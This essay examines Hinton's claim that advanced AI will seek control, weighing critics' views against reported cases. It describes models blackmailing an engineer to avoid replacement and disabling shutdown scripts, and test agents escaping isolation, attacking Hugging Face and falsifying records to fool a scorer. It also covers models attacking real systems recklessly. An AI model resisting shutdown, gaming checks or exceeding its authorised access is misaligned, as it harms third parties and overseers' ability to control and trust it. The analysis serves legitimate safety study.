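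Since August 2025 Hinton has offered his own answer to the takeover claim. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports his talk at that year's Ai4 conference, where he said that keeping AI submissive is "not going to work" because much smarter systems will find ways around any restriction. He compared their power over people to an adult's power to bribe a three-year-old with candy. He wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead, so that it cares about people even when it is more powerful than they are. He said the only existing model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

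Hinton's argument still applies under this proposal, but the AI's main goal is different. A caring AI might still set its own subgoals and find control useful, but it would use that control for people's benefit. By the same reasoning about goal preservation, it would also try to keep its goal of caring for people. Hinton said that most caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct "because they don't want us to die". Zhao (2025) reported that in December 2025 he still held that such an AI would keep its values even if it could rewrite its own code. He seems to have become less sure since then. In a talk in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether the instinct could last in systems able to change their own code, according to a news agency account relayed in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

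But if training produced something slightly different from care, the AI would have as much reason to protect that as it would to protect real care. Developers would have to get the AI's goals right while they could still correct them. Hinton seems to accept this. According to Egan, he said at Ai4 in August 2026 that people might be able to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control".

LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own. He wrote on LinkedIn that evolution had given parents such instincts, and that as a side effect people and many other animals also look after helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. But LeCun's guardrails include subservience to humans, which Hinton expects a smarter system to get around. LeCun also disputes that mothers and babies are the only model. In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About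 Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that most people have no problem leading groups of people smarter than themselves. That is true in offices and armies, but a clever adviser is only slightly smarter than the boss, is subject to the same laws and can be fired.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN at the 2025 conference that maternal instincts were "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. She identifies a weakness in the comparison with a mother and baby. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and few adults would want to live that way however kind the mother was. Li does not explain how people could keep their agency among systems much smarter than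 they are. She also calls AI a tool without addressing Hinton's argument that AI systems will choose their own subgoals.

Two other speakers at the conferences held views closer to Hinton's. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI systems to keep resisting shutdown and blackmailing people. He thought it smarter to build collaborative relationships with them than to try to instil human values in them. In 2026 Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), called the agents that had escaped their test environments amoral rather than evil. He said they were just trying to complete their goals, and that developers should make AI care about humanity. His description fits Hinton's argument well, because it does not attribute a wish for power to the agents.

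### The complaint about distraction

Some critics object less to the argument than to the attention it gets. The technology writer Paris Marx complains that warnings like Hinton's draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, by Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), calls claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and considers the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build AGI a bigger threat.

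Whether Hinton's warnings distract from more important priorities, as Marx argues, is a separate question from whether his argument is sound. Hinton does not treat the two kinds of danger as competing concerns. At Ai4 in 2026, after Li had criticised "doomerism" on a panel with him, he said that companies investing in AI have an interest in telling the public both that AI will not go rogue and that it will not cause mass unemployment.

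## What AI systems have done

Hinton now backs his argument with real cases, above all a model that blackmailed an engineer and the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Bad behaviour by an AI does not confirm his prediction on its own. A case would match it closely only if the answer to all four of these questions were yes:

1. Did the system gain control, or keep control that it was about to lose?
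2. Was control a means to another goal?
3. Did the system seek more control than its task needed?
4. Do systems with quite different goals do the same?

An AI that imitates a villain from a novel might seek control without having worked out that control is useful. An AI that breaks into a computer because the answer is stored there has set itself a subgoal but may have no use for control in general. A single case also can't show that agents with different goals end up seeking the same things.

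### Blackmail and the off switch

Hinton's blackmail example probably comes from experiments published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the original test in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic later tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own.

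*Agentic misalignment* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the experiments used the models as autonomous agents in simulated companies and examined what happened when an agent's goals conflicted with the company's changing direction. Some agents chose blackmail or corporate espionage, either to achieve their assigned goals or to preserve their autonomy.

Blackmail is an attempt to keep control through persuasion, so these cases resemble what Hinton predicts about survival. But his argument explains the blackmail only when the new system would drop the old one's goal, which gives the agent a reason to stay running. An agent that resorts to blackmail even when the new system would pursue the same goal equally well must have some other reason, since staying in place does nothing for the goal. The threat was also meant only to stop the replacement, which is much less than seeking control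 in general.

One objection is that the scenarios were contrived. An office assistant would rarely find proof of an affair just as the person involved was about to replace it. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, though they do establish that training had not reliably ruled it out. Another objection is that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and a secret affair discovered just before a dismissal is an obvious set-up for blackmail. This explanation would not reduce the harm to the engineer, but it would change how we should expect models to behave in other situations. A model that follows stories should behave worst in dramatic situations, while an agent that reasons from its goals could be just as dangerous in ordinary ones.

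Brad Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) that the persona a model adopts, or the rewards it received in training, could make it tend to seek power whether or not power is useful. Hinton's reasoning about subgoals would not explain such a tendency.

A simpler experiment also led to a dispute about motive in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script and carried on in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they did not.

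Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this was self-preservation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, but not which instruction took priority. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority even over unfinished work, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models and found that some still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, up to 97% of the time in one set-up. Resistance also varied with how strongly the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

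Rajamanoharan and Nanda have the better explanation for o3. Their explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that disables its off switch to finish some arithmetic is doing roughly what Stuart Russell's coffee robot does. The experiment suggests that people can sometimes prevent this behaviour by stating their priorities clearly, as LeCun would expect, but Palisade's later results show that this does not work for every model.

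### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident Hinton cites most readily occurred while OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. The test included no staged threat to the agents. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

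Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents could already work out the answers by a shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using it. The three researchers, two from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. People had first assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, describes an AI that attacked the company because it thought the answer key might be on its servers.

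The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, so an agent assigned one of them could pass only by cheating. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

The investigators had AI analysts label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
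|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figure of 66 comes closest to Hinton's prediction, since broad access is useful for many things. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped it would turn up something useful to share. This suggests how pursuing one task can turn into a search for broader control, since an agent that does not know what will help has reason to collect whatever access it can.

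However, these labels are weak evidence. The investigators did not have time to check them carefully, and the analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators also could not question the unreleased model behind the other 95%.

The agents' later behaviour looks more like pursuing a subgoal than wanting control for its own sake. The agent that handed out the most work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to exploit, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. On 13 July, agents obtained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software repository, but the investigators do not know whether the agents used it. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that noticed they had lost access to systems they had been using. Two decided to wait, and the third told the other agents that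 a credential no longer worked. The attack had mostly died down by then, so these reactions are poor evidence of what the agents would have done to keep access they still needed.

Some agents also gave up their own chances for the group. Other agents asked them to end their runs early or risk crashing them, so that the rest could learn from the result. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This seems to conflict with the idea that nearly every agent will try to survive. Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself may apply here, and an agent that thinks it has already failed loses little by stopping. But neither point explains why agents helped others when doing so did nothing for their own task. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in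 certain cases, which is a simpler explanation than any reasoning about power.

Hinton's account of the attack needs correcting. According to Ma, he said in September that the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers and hide what they had done. The agents did try to falsify records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised as other commands. The investigators took these to be small tests. But whenever the agents explained why they wanted to falsify something, they aimed to fool the automated scorer. This could still have misled people, since they would have read the same records.

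Many of the agents knew they were cheating, so Ben Goertzel's defence of them also fails. Egan quotes him as saying in early August, before the investigators published their report, that "They didn't know they're cheating." But these agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. However, such concerns rarely changed what an agent did, and the agents almost never considered telling a human.

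The agents could recognise an ethical problem, as GPT-4o did when David Thorstad questioned it, but most of them went ahead anyway when under pressure to pass a test. This is relevant to Thorstad's argument that an agent's other values may stop it from pursuing something useful.

The attack therefore matches much of Hinton's prediction. The agents gained control of computers and directed one another's work, mostly as a means of passing the test, and went far beyond what anyone had authorised. It is harder to judge whether they went beyond what the task needed, because the task was impossible with any legitimate amount of access. The attack also provides no comparison across different goals, since the agents had different programs to exploit but were all trying to get a pass from the same scorer.

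### The Claude incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. The agents were working alone, so neither a message board nor loyalty to other agents can explain the attacks. Each model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

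Claude Mythos 5 set itself a chain of subgoals while trying to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account to publish the package and an email address to open the account, and it first tried to get the email address by finding money for a phone number. Like Omohundro's bank-robbing chess robot, it looked for money as a means to its task. It stopped looking once it found a free email service, as one would expect of an agent that sought money only for that purpose.

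In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic identified two faults, which it calls "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", where it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could hurt someone.

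The models behaved differently from one another, and a search for control in general does not explain their behaviour very well. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that wanted as much access as possible would have had no reason to try to stop, or to care much whether it had permission.

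Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It was judging its own products, though it has since agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which makes the finding on oversight a little less reassuring. Still, recklessness best fits the published evidence. Newer models still act recklessly, but less often. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

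Recklessness as an explanation is partly compatible with Hinton's argument. A reckless agent will take control whenever its job requires it, as he predicts. But recklessness gives the agent no reason to keep gathering control after the job is finished, or to seek control when it can do the job without it.

### Did instrumental convergence predict this?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, rejects instrumental convergence as an explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Arepo counts the concept among sweeping predictions that were made before there was evidence to test them and that have mostly failed. Arepo argues that the definition has been so unclear that the concept may never have predicted anything definite, and that even on the most charitable reading it is a poor guide to how AI behaves. The essay opens with Dmitri Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI "are not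 easily identified from the armchair". Arepo is not an expert in the field and calls the essay a work in progress.

Critics are right that Hinton's argument is vague. If an agent steals a credential, a believer can call it resource acquisition, and if the agent gives up its own run to help others, the believer can point to an exception for copies or for hopeless tasks. Hinton's version of the theory predicts neither result, because it does not specify in advance which agents will seek control, under what conditions, or how much.

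Arepo goes too far, though, if the charge is that the idea has had no predictive success. In 2026 agents acquired resources nobody had assigned to them and worked around restrictions, as Omohundro had expected. How strongly this supports the idea depends on whether other explanations fit the same behavior. Developers reward agents for passing tests, and an agent that has learned to pass by any available means would also steal credentials and tamper with a scorer. That explanation needs no general thesis about agents with different goals. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents a wide range of goals and ample opportunity to gain control that their tasks did not require, then see how many took it.

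### Why the risk may still be low

Agents that strongly tend to seek control still can't take over if they are not capable enough. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet able to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

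METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against Hinton's takeover claim, which concerns systems far more capable than these. Limited capability may also protect people less than it seems. Taylor argues that models could become very good at particular tasks, such as hacking, while remaining bad at judging whether a larger plan can work. Such a model could do serious damage while trying to gain power, even if the attempt had no chance of success.
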